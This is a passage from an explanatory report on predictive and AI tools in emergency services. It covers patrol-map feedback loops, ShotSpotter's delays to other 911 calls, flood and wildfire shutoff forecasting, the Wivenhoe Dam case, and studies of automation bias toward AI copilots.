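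One way to reduce the feedback problem is to forecast only from phoned-in reports. In the ten-week example, the totals would then be 61 and 60, so the false gap would stop growing. But the patrol would still go to the first district every week, because the rule sends it to the district with the higher total, however small the lead. The police would also have to change the rule, for example by dividing patrol time in proportion to the records. A forecast based on phone calls would also undercount crime in places where people distrust the police, and miss offences that nobody phones in.

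Ensign and colleagues propose keeping the patrol-found records but discounting them. Suppose a patrol spends 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and finds one incident a day in each. That produces 90 records from the first district and 10 from the second. If the software randomly discards 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, 9 remain in each, which matches the equal crime rates. The researchers tested this on PredPol by filtering its input data, without altering the software. In 300 simulated years for each pair of districts, the filtered forecasts stayed around the correct split, though they were still noisy. The method needs some patrols in every district, because no correction can recover incidents from a place that patrols never visit.

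This problem should affect ambulance maps much less. People usually phone for an ambulance regardless of where the nearest one is parked, so moving it does not add emergencies to the records. Dubai's map probably includes both incidents that people phoned in and incidents that patrols found. Residents presumably report most burglaries and gas leaks, but Gulf News describes police sending additional patrols to places with repeated fights, where those patrols may record fights that nobody would have phoned in. A police force could check for this by marking each record as phoned-in or patrol-found and comparing maps made from each set.

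### Gunshot alerts and slower responses to other calls

Coverage calculations also depend on how many units are free, and automated alerts can keep units occupied. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to listen for gunfire. Software classifies and locates the sound, a reviewer at the company checks it, and the police send a patrol. Its main attraction is that it can detect gunfire that people don't report. Research in Washington, DC, and Oakland found that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call.

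Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used this gradual rollout to estimate the effect on other callers. They compared the change in response times after a district got the sensors with the change over the same period in districts that did not yet have them or never got them. Their data cover 2016 to 2022, and the main analysis includes only the most urgent ordinary category of 911 calls.

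| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of ShotSpotter |
|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | About 5 minutes | About 1 minute longer (23%) |
| Time from call to arrival | About 13 minutes | Nearly 2 minutes longer (13%) |
| Chance that the call leads to an arrest | 3% | About 0.3 percentage points lower (9%) |

ShotSpotter alerts probably caused the delay by occupying officers who also answered 911 calls. Chicago sent police to about 70 alerts a day. Each alert occupied about three officers for around 20 minutes at the scene, which came to roughly 75 officer-hours a day. Dispatchers gave the alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls and sent the same patrols to both. Dispatch was delayed by 27% when a district had fewer officers on duty than the median, and by 14% when it had more. Each additional alert in a district on a given day added about 6 seconds to the average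 time to dispatch and 8 seconds to the average time to arrival.

This is fairly strong evidence for an effect that nobody could test in a randomised trial, but it comes from a working paper. Arrival times are missing for about 45% of calls, probably because police forgot to report them, so the dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result. Chicago also opened new police data centres in many of the same districts around the same time, though the results held when Topper and Ferrazares accounted for them. The estimates became too imprecise to rule out zero effect when they excluded the districts that never got sensors.

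SoundThinking denies that its product slows other responses. Its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), published three months before that draft of the Chicago paper, argues that the sensors reveal unreported gunfire, which increases demand for police, and that dispatchers rightly put less serious calls behind it. This comes close to conceding that other callers wait longer. It also does not explain the Chicago result, because the delayed calls had the same priority as the alerts.

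SoundThinking's evidence mostly concerns how fast police reach gunfire. Its *Does ShotSpotter increase response times to other 911 calls?* cites research in Kansas City, where the sensors detected shots a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarises research on Chicago and Kansas City and reports faster police responses to gunfire. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026) disputes this benefit for Detroit. Even if police everywhere reach shootings sooner, they could still take longer to respond to other 911 calls.

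Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024, which allowed a rough test of the effect of removing them. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares response times for urgent calls that did not involve gunshots in the six months before and after the shutdown. Responses became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had sensors before the shutdown, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, objects in the company's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this compares summer with winter and credits the shutdown with a citywide improvement. Both objections are sound. His complaint that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls is weaker, because the question is whether the sensors make other callers wait longer.

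Clark adds that a year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect. The project's website does include one for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, in which response times fell by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is in line with Topper and Ferrazares's estimate. However, violent crime also fell by 11.3% in the former sensor areas, which could have freed patrols even without the shutdown. According to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), the project's director, Robert Vargas, acknowledged that he had not set out to "establish definitive causation" and promised a causal analysis for August 2026.

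How much delay is acceptable depends partly on how many alerts are real, and the published figures are far apart and based on different ways of counting uncertain cases. SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy, but it relies on police to report errors, so an alert that nobody disputes counts as correct. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police confirmed only 13% of the alerts in its sample as shootings, and spent 426.9 hours investigating the rest. The auditors counted an alert as confirmed only if police established that a shooting had happened, although someone can fire a gun and leave no evidence. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, and New York's police reject confirmed shootings as a measure of the system's performance.

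The benefits are also in dispute. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of gun victims. Clark cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago, because gunshot victims were less likely to die in areas with sensors. Both could be right, since faster help can save people without preventing shootings. In that case, a city that buys the sensors without hiring more police helps gunshot victims partly by diverting police from other people in danger.

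### Why a map is harder to override than an alert

A map that recommends waiting positions rarely makes dispatchers aware that they have a decision to make, whereas a gunshot alert does so even if the rules leave them little choice. The Copenhagen alert prompted dispatchers to reconsider a particular call, and the Swedish ranking gave advice on which of several patients should get the ambulance. A coloured map stays on the screen, and a patrol already waiting where the software put it will remain there unless someone thinks of moving it.

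Rejecting a recommended position requires an officer to consider how a move would affect the rest of the city, whereas she can reject an alert because she doubts a single call. In the four-zone example, moving the unit from quiet zone B to busy zone A would leave C without cover. She may still be right to move it, perhaps because a football match is about to end in A, but she would have trouble proving it. If nothing then happens in A, as is likely in any given hour, she may seem to have ignored good advice for no reason.

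Areas without colour can look safe, just as a copilot's lack of alerts can. A blank zone may mean that the model predicts few calls there or that it has little data about the zone. In the feedback example, the second district would look much quieter than the first although it had just as many incidents. An officer who relies on the map could easily make an omission error there. Flood and fire maps can mislead in the same way when a blank area is outside the model's coverage.

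Dubai's adjustable boundaries may help, since an operator who thinks the map is wrong can redraw a patrol area instead of ignoring a suggestion. But the software now recommends boundary changes too, so operators could also come to accept the redrawn map without question.

A centre could make the choice explicit by asking a supervisor to pick between two plans at the start of each shift. For the four-zone town, the screen could show that units in B and D can reach all expected calls, while units in A and C can reach 80%. It could hatch zones with too little data and use a separate mark for zones that no free unit can reach in time. If the supervisor chose the lower-scoring plan, she could record why, so that reviewers could later compare her choices with the software's.

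The claim that maps are harder to override is based on how they work rather than on counts of what officers do. A centre could test it with a trial like those in Copenhagen and Sweden, randomising whole shifts instead of single calls. The trial should measure both how closely units matched the advice and arrival times across the whole city, including the blank zones.

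## Forecasts behind evacuations, road closures and power cuts

A map used to position patrols affects how soon help arrives, but a map of where a flood or fire will spread can lead an officer to close a road, cut off electricity, release water from a dam or tell thousands of people to leave their homes.

A decision to close a riverside road starts with gauges that measure the river's height and a weather service that forecasts the rain. A model uses both to estimate how deep the floodwater will be over the coming hours. Software lays this estimate over a map of roads, homes, hospitals and power lines to show what the water would reach. The centre compares the predicted risk with a threshold that someone chose in advance, and an official with authority over the road decides whether to close it. A mistake at any stage affects the later ones. For example, if the map omits a new housing estate,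 the centre may not think to evacuate it, even if the predicted depths are accurate.

### How likely a flood must be to justify closing a road

The threshold should depend on what it costs to act and what it costs not to. Suppose closing the road costs $20,000 in staff time, detours and delays, whether or not a flood comes. Leaving it open during a flood costs an average of $1,000,000, counting rescues, damage and the risk of deaths. The average cost of leaving it open is therefore $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability of a flood. Closing the road is cheaper on average when

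$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where p is the probability of a flood, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. Here the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2%.

Suppose a model puts the probability at 1% when it is really 4%. Leaving the road open appears to cost $10,000 on average, so an officer who follows the rule leaves it open. The true average is $40,000, twice the cost of closing. Over 100 such decisions, the centre would save $2 million in closures and lose about $4 million in four floods.

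The officer would be unlikely to notice the error. The road would stay dry 24 times out of 25, and the chance of no flood in ten such forecasts is about two in three (0.96^10). She could use the model for a whole season and conclude that it works well.

The opposite error costs less in this example. If the model predicts 4% and the true probability is 1%, the centre spends $20,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000. Some large errors don't change the decision, because the road closes whether the model predicts 10% or 40%. A centre therefore needs to know how well calibrated a model is near the threshold, as well as how accurate it is overall.

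The threshold also varies from road to road. If a road is the only route to a hospital, closing it might cost $100,000, which would raise the threshold to 10%. An officer who knows about the hospital has a good reason to override a recommendation based on the usual 2%.

L counts only the losses that an order would prevent, so it depends on whether people obey. If half of drivers ignored the barriers, closing the road would avoid about half the loss, and the threshold would double to 4%. A few weeks after a wildfire in 2017, Santa Barbara County in California warned residents of Montecito about a rainstorm, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet. The county addressed its alerts to the "voluntary evacuation zone" for wildfires. Many residents thought leaving was optional, and others did not want to evacuate a second time in a month. The storm set off a mudslide that killed 23 people.

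### Flood forecasts in Honolulu and Florida

Honolulu plans to use AI to detect floods early. In October 2026 the city's emergency management director, Randal Collins, told the council that a pilot could be running by June 2027, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier*. The council has allocated $300,000 to the project. The department will combine existing monitoring systems with new cameras and gauges, and machine learning will analyse the data and flag threats to officials.

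Collins promised that an official would review and verify all of the system's conclusions. "There will always, always be a human element to this," he said. This review should catch many false alerts, since an official can look at the camera image before acting. But if the software misses rising water, the official has no alert to review. Staff would also have to check a sample of the images it did not flag, especially during heavy rain, as with the calls that an AI call-taker closes.

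Florida's transport department has signed a multi-year contract with Geolava, a company that forecasts which roads will flood. Geolava's software, Terra, uses aerial, satellite and street-level images to track the condition of roads and drains. It might detect a drain slowly filling with silt, for instance, and raise the predicted risk for the road above it. The company's chief executive, Hantz Févry, claims in Tom's Guide's *Will your neighborhood flood during a hurricane?* that it forecasts flood risk on Florida's roads with about 87% accuracy.

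That is a supplier's claim, and the figure means little without the number of roads that flooded. If 5% of road sections flood in a storm, a model that never predicts a flood is right about 95% of them. Févry does not say how many floods the software missed or how many of its warnings were false.

He calls the product "decision support, not a decision-maker" and says that engineers and city staff receive evidence and a time range with each forecast. Geolava plans to judge its success partly by whether storm-related road closures decrease. Closures could decrease because crews repaired the drains in time, or because the model underestimated the risk and officials left dangerous roads open. The company would also need to count flooded roads that stayed open.

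### California's power shutoffs

Strong winds can blow branches into power lines and start fires, so utilities in California sometimes switch lines off in advance. In May 2026, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to 4,583 customers in 15 counties, including 232 in a programme for people with medical needs, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026).

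PG&E begins with two machine-learning models. One, trained on about 650,000 past outages, estimates the chance that the weather will cause an outage at a given place and hour. The other estimates the chance that such an outage would start a fire. Multiplying the two gives the chance of ignition. A third model estimates how likely a fire would be to become catastrophic. PG&E also sends its data daily to Technosylva, a supplier that simulates more than 100 million fires to predict where they could spread.

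PG&E considers a shutoff only in dry, windy conditions, including humidity below 30% and sustained winds above 19 miles per hour. It then looks at the combined probability of a catastrophic fire, the speed and flame length of simulated fires, and any known problems with trees or equipment. According to a flowchart in the report, PG&E turns off the power if an area meets any one of these criteria, but according to the accompanying text, no single threshold requires a shutoff. This leaves it unclear whether the officer in charge is confirming that a rule has been met or exercising judgement.

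Before the decision, a Risk-Benefit Tool applies a version of the cost and loss rule to each circuit. It divides the wildfire harm a shutoff could prevent by the harm the shutoff would cause, and a result above one supports a shutoff. All 31 circuits passed this test in May.

The result depends heavily on how the tool weights each kind of harm. It estimates deaths from a shutoff using the minutes customers go without power and a death rate based on earlier shutoffs and large blackouts, such as the one that hit New York in 2003. Most customers get notice of a planned shutoff, so figures from sudden blackouts may overstate the danger. The tool also gives extra weight to rare disasters, a policy choice that others could reasonably make differently.

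It is also unclear how the tool accounts for the chance that a fire starts. The inputs that PG&E lists include the consequences of a simulated fire but not the probability of ignition, and the report refers readers to other filings for the full method. If the tool left out that probability, it would compare L with C instead of pL with C. In the road example, L is 50 times C, so an officer who made the same comparison would close the road however unlikely a flood was.

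A meteorologist can recommend a shutoff even if the result is below one, because the simulations cover only eight hours of fire spread and can understate the risk. The officer in charge makes the final decision. In May, the officer approved the shutoff at 5:40 on a Sunday morning, after PG&E's emergency centre had been preparing for more than two days.

Crews who inspected the lines afterwards found a broken crossarm, a broken insulator, a detached ground wire and a balloon caught on a line. PG&E then simulated the fires that might have started at those places. It runs these simulations after every shutoff, and says the state's fire agency and utility regulator also use Technosylva's model.

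The broken equipment is good evidence that the wind was dangerous. The simulated fires are weaker evidence, because they rely on the same fire-spread model as the original forecast. If the model makes fires spread too fast, it will exaggerate both the danger forecast before a shutoff and the benefit estimated afterwards. PG&E says its own studies have compared simulations with real fires, which is a better test. But the regulator published Technosylva's *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis* (2021) with a letter explaining that its staff had not independently validated the findings.

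Officers face pressure both to cut power and to keep it on. A PG&E shutoff in 2019 affected about a million customers and led to a fine of more than $100 million, although inspections found 550 cases of wind damage that could have started fires. Energy Central's *Rising Fire Risk Prompts Utilities to Deliberately Cut Power* summarises these figures from Bloomberg. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports* argues that shutoff decisions often lack transparency and consistency. Publishing each circuit's ratio, with the ignition probability and the reason for any override, would make the decisions easier to compare.

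### A hurricane graphic made with a chatbot

PG&E's forecasts go through several models and a team of meteorologists, but an official can now produce something that looks like a forecast without either. After Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm in 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with an AI chatbot, of where it might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong winds. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about the graphic from a meteorologist and described it in an interview with Grist, which reported it in October 2026.

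According to Myers, the manager wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and the AI "did what he wanted it to do". He had asked for help with communication, but the AI gave him a claim about the weather. The account does not link the graphic to any evacuation or injury. An official who saw it could still have moved crews or closed roads in the wrong place, because a polished map may not show whether a meteorologist has checked it.

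Most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and other experts believe that many do so anyway, often through personal or free accounts. Supervisors cannot easily review AI advice if they do not know that staff have used it. Inexperienced staff may benefit most from AI help with an urgent warning, but they are the least able to recognise mistakes in that help.

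Using AI to improve the wording of a warning is safer when an officer supplies the facts. EM1, a company that will take part in Honolulu's working group, has a model that rewrites alerts. In a demonstration for Grist, the model revised a New Mexico county's flood warning, which had not identified the sender or the area at risk. The new version named the county but left blanks for the location of the flood and the area to evacuate. The officer can see from the blanks what she still has to find out. None of EM1's roughly 100 government and school customers uses the software to automate extreme weather alerts.

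### The 2011 Brisbane flood and the Wivenhoe Dam litigation

In January 2011, water released from Wivenhoe Dam contributed to flooding in Brisbane and Ipswich, Australia. The engineers who operated the dam used conventional computer models, not AI. The long court case that followed examined in unusual detail how officials should act on an uncertain forecast.

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water and has spare capacity to hold back floods. A manual required the engineers to protect the dam from structural failure first, then prevent urban flooding, and finally keep rural bridges open. Releasing water early would leave more room for heavy rain but submerge some of the bridges. Holding it back to keep them open could force the engineers to release much more later.

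They had rainfall and river-level readings from more than 100 automatic stations, a set of programs called the Real Time Flood Model, and forecasts from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The figures below come from the NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). A cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

| Time in January 2011 | Lake level (metres) | Water entering (cubic metres per second) | Water released (cubic metres per second) | Rain forecast for one day (mm) | Rain forecast for four days (mm) |
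|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th, 11 am | 67.81 | 2,225 | 50 | 20–30 | 50–150 |
| 8th, 11 am | 68.59 | 1,399 | 1,085 | 30–50 | 100–300 |
| 9th, 11 am | 68.54 | 1,646 | 1,332 | 40–60 | 75–300 |
| 10th, 11 am | 71.95 | 8,059 | 2,044 | 50–100 | 75–225 |
| 11th, 10 am | 74.10 | 9,606 | 3,533 | Over 100 | 40–120 |
| 11th, 7 pm | 74.97 | 6,876 | 7,464 | Not listed | Not listed |

The forecasts gave ranges without probabilities, so the engineers could not compare a probability with a threshold. They also had to work out where the rain would fall. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, and rain there would raise the river that had to carry any released water, but would not fill the lake.

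The four-day forecast was a coloured map of Australia with one estimate for every 2,500 square kilometres, an area larger than some of the catchments the engineers were managing. Expert witnesses who later studied the map for 8 January gave rainfall readings ranging from 151 to 200 mm. Estimates of how much water would enter the lake differed even more, from 468 million to 1,048 million cubic metres, partly because they were based on different assumptions about how much rain would be lost before reaching it.

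On the morning of 9 January, Terry Malone, one of the four engineers, warned in an email that heavy runoff could follow. The engineers met that afternoon and kept releases at about 1,400 cubic metres per second, which left two important bridges open. The one-day forecast was 40 to 60 mm of rain, but between 124 and 210 mm fell that day in the three catchments above the dam. By the next morning the lake had risen by more than three metres. On 11 January the engineers had to release far more water to protect the dam.

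About 23,000 homes and businesses flooded, according to InDaily Qld's *Dam devastation* (2022). The trial court found that the dam's releases made up between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, just upstream of urban Brisbane.

Thousands of flood victims sued the dam's owner, Seqwater, another state-owned company, SunWater, and the State of Queensland. They won at trial in the NSW Supreme Court in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The judge found that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy and deciding on releases, and that they had not followed it. He described their conduct as "systemic failures" rather than reasonable mistakes under pressure.

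Seqwater won its appeal in 2021. The NSW Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take account of predicted rain, including the four-day forecasts, but disagreed on two other points.

One issue was how to predict the lake's level. The victims' expert had chosen a strategy by assuming that the dam would release no water during the forecast period. If 500 cubic metres enter the lake every second for four days and the same amount leaves, the level does not change. Engineers who ignore the outflow will predict an extra 173 million cubic metres, and may switch to a more drastic strategy to deal with a rise that will not happen. The appeal judges held that the manual did not require this assumption, and their ruling undermined most of the findings of negligence. Any predictive overlay can cause the same confusion if officers do not know whether it includes the effect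 of their own actions.

The other point was which legal standard applied. The trial judge had used the ordinary standard of reasonable care, but the appeal judges held that a more lenient one in a Queensland statute applied. The statute protects public authorities from liability unless their conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The appeal judges gave weight to the fact that four experienced engineers had agreed on what to do, and that Seqwater's two engineers had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater.

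The appeal judges found only that waiting for the meeting was not unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable, which does not show that holding the water back was the right decision. Malone conceded in evidence that by 11 am on 9 January the only reasonable course was to release more water, and the judges accepted that he was speaking of what he knew at the time. They also warned against hindsight, since some urban flooding would have occurred even if the dam had released nothing.

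Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2022, and Seqwater did not have to pay the flood victims anything. SunWater and the State had already agreed to pay A$440 million, InDaily Qld reported.

### More time than in dispatch, but orders are harder to reverse

Unlike most dispatchers, the officials in California and Brisbane had days to decide, so they could check a forecast against other information. PG&E compares its fire forecasts with warnings from federal agencies, and about 12 hours before a planned shutoff its meteorologists switch from forecasts to live weather station readings. A dispatcher may have only the caller's answers to check an alert against.

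The extra time helps only if officers are willing to change the plan. Brisbane's engineers had time to call a meeting but kept to their strategy for several more hours. Waiting usually improves a forecast, but it also leaves less time to warn people or release water safely.

Mistakes also affect more people at once. In the May shutoff, one officer approved cutting power to thousands of customers, 24 of whom had received no warning.

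Unlike an ambulance, water released from Wivenhoe Dam can't be recalled. It takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill and another 10 to reach central Brisbane. After a power shutoff, crews have to inspect the lines before they can restore service. An unnecessary evacuation may put people in more danger on the road than they faced at home.

Command centres can use the extra time to prepare for an order before deciding whether to give it. In May PG&E warned 7,440 customers of a possible shutoff and later cancelled the plan for 2,802 of them. People may take the next warning less seriously after a cancellation, but a cancelled warning does far less harm than an unnecessary power cut.

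The cost and loss rule supports this approach. In the road example, suppose a crew with barriers can wait beside the river for $1,000 and always close the road before the water reaches it. If a flood comes, the centre still pays $20,000 for the closure but avoids the $1,000,000 loss, saving $980,000. Sending the crew is therefore worthwhile at any flood probability above about 0.1% (1,000 ÷ 980,000). The mistaken forecast of 1% was well above that threshold, so it would have justified sending the crew even though it was too low to justify closing the road.

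## Why officers follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

How well an officer decides with a copilot depends on what she does when its advice is right and what she does when it is wrong. Three numbers give their combined accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Here p is how often the advice is right, a is how often the officer decides correctly when the advice is right, and r is how often she decides correctly when it is wrong. Under-reliance lowers a, and automation bias lowers r.

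As an illustration with invented numbers, let p = 0.90, a = 0.97 and r = 0.30. The combined accuracy is then 0.873 + 0.030, or 90.3%. Suppose the officer would be right 85% of the time without the copilot, both in the cases it gets right and in those it gets wrong. Over 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | Decisions | Right without the copilot | Right with the copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 900 | 765 | 873 |
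| Advice is wrong | 100 | 85 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 903 |

The copilot prevents 108 errors and causes 55, so the centre sees a clear improvement. But the officer fails in 70 of the 100 cases where the advice is wrong, the only cases where she needs to disagree with it. Her judgement adds only 0.3 percentage points to the 90% accuracy she would have reached by accepting every suggestion. The centre would never notice from its overall results how small this gain is.

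The total also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the 55 new errors did about twice as much harm on average as the 108 that the copilot prevents, the centre would be no better off. An officer who used the right advice equally well, but was still right 85% of the time when the advice was wrong, would be right 95.8% of the time overall. If she ignored the copilot altogether, she would be right 85% of the time, so in this example under-reliance could reduce accuracy even more than blind obedience.

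### Following a computer against the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that provides real values for all three numbers. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises it, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in more detail.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

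Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct information was on the screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, it raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. On the other 12, students without the aid were almost always right, while students with it were right less than half the time. In the formula, p was 0.88, a was 0.94 and r was 0.47.

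The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits Skitka's explanation that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

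In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and virtually all of the professional pilots shut down the engine. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A command centre should therefore be wary of surveys in which officers say they always check the copilot.

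Like dispatchers, the students in the simulator had to watch for rare events while a continuous task took up most of their attention. But they were earning course credit, and nobody could die if they pressed the wrong button. They also had gauges they knew were completely accurate. A dispatcher can check the copilot's advice only against a frightened caller's description, so she would find an error harder to prove, and following the copilot would more often be reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to automated advice when it was harder to check.

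A colleague at the next desk may not reduce these errors much. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a supervisor has other calls to watch. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that a second person will automatically catch what the first misses.

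### Doctors given faulty advice by language models

The aid in the simulator gave short instructions, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Two recent randomised studies have tested how doctors respond to such explanations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

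About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors in the group whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The errors affected only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half stayed the same, the loss on the affected cases would be about 28 points.

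The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice, not whether they would have done better alone. In the group with errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, which is far more than a centre should accept from a copilot. The doctors had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and had trained to spot such errors, yet many still missed them, which is more worrying for dispatch. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy ratings beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

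A study in Madrid, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), came closer to the conditions of a live emergency call. In the study, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A copilot listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses and questions without the doctor asking. The software randomly showed the suggestions in some consultations and hid them in the rest. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

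Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 75% of consultations with the copilot and 65% without it, a statistically significant improvement. But a dispatcher can't try three responses to see which is right, so the doctor's first diagnosis is a better comparison. It was correct in 56% of consultations with the copilot and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

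The published counts allow an estimate of how these results divide between right and wrong advice. The estimate assumes that, when the copilot was right, the doctors who were right were exactly those whose first diagnosis matched its suggestion.

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's suggestion was right | 73 of 120 (61%) | 89 of 140 (64%) |
| Doctor was right when the copilot was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
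| Doctor was right when the copilot was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Seeing the copilot's suggestion raised the doctors' accuracy by about 18 points when the suggestion was right and lowered it by about the same amount when the suggestion was wrong. The net effect was positive only because the copilot was right more often than wrong. The last row covers just 20 correct diagnoses, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The study measured over-reliance by how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the copilot. They did so in 57% of its errors when they could see its suggestion and 40% when they could not, a difference that was also not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

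The 40% shows that doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, probably because some cases mislead both. Without seeing any advice, the doctors were right in only 30% of the cases that the copilot got wrong, compared with 51% overall. It may therefore be too optimistic to assume, as in the invented example, that an officer is right 85% of the time whether or not the copilot is wrong. If a caller describes a crush injury as a fall, the description can mislead the dispatcher as easily as it misleads the copilot.

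Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the copilot helped most in the hardest cases and seemed to do harm in the easiest quarter. This doesn't show that dispatchers should turn a copilot off for routine calls. The researchers called a case easy if doctors without the copilot had done well on it, and some of those doctors would have been lucky. The doctors with the copilot would then look worse by comparison even if the copilot had no effect.

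The study tested the copilot on deliberately difficult cases, with doctors working in a quiet room at home and dealing with one patient at a time. Consultations with the copilot took 35 seconds longer on average. A family doctor can probably spare 35 seconds, but that is more than half of the minute in which a high-performing dispatch centre should recognise a cardiac arrest.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model raises p, but not necessarily r. Doctors and dispatchers could become worse at catching wrong advice as they see less of it.

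### A robot in a staged fire

Reliance may also increase when people believe they are in danger. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot in an ordinary situation, then decided whether to follow it in an apparent fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes what happened.

The researchers recruited 42 people, mostly students, and did not tell them the real purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped and a researcher announced that it had broken down. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm.

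When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a doorway with exit signs, but they all followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the fire itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered less alarming explanations. The volunteers may have realised they were not in danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it.

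The experiment is weak evidence of how often a dispatcher would follow a faulty copilot. The volunteers had no training and no responsibility for anyone else, and they had never seen a fire in that building. A dispatcher handles emergencies every day and isn't in the burning building. The contrast with the earlier simulations is more useful, because it suggests that a centre could underestimate reliance on a copilot by testing it only in a calm training room.

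### Why officers stop checking

Workload is the most obvious cause of automation bias. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the bias is most dangerous when people have little time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The paper offers no new data, but all three conditions are common in dispatch. A copilot may not reduce the workload enough to leave time for checking its advice. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the work just as hard as students without it and were no better at following the moving target.

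Rare errors also make checking feel pointless. If 1% of a copilot's suggestions are wrong and an officer receives 40 in a shift, she will get a wrong one every two or three shifts on average. Checking each suggestion for 20 seconds would take more than 13 minutes a shift. She would spend about 33 minutes confirming correct advice for each error she found. During a busy night, she could easily decide to spend that time on callers instead.

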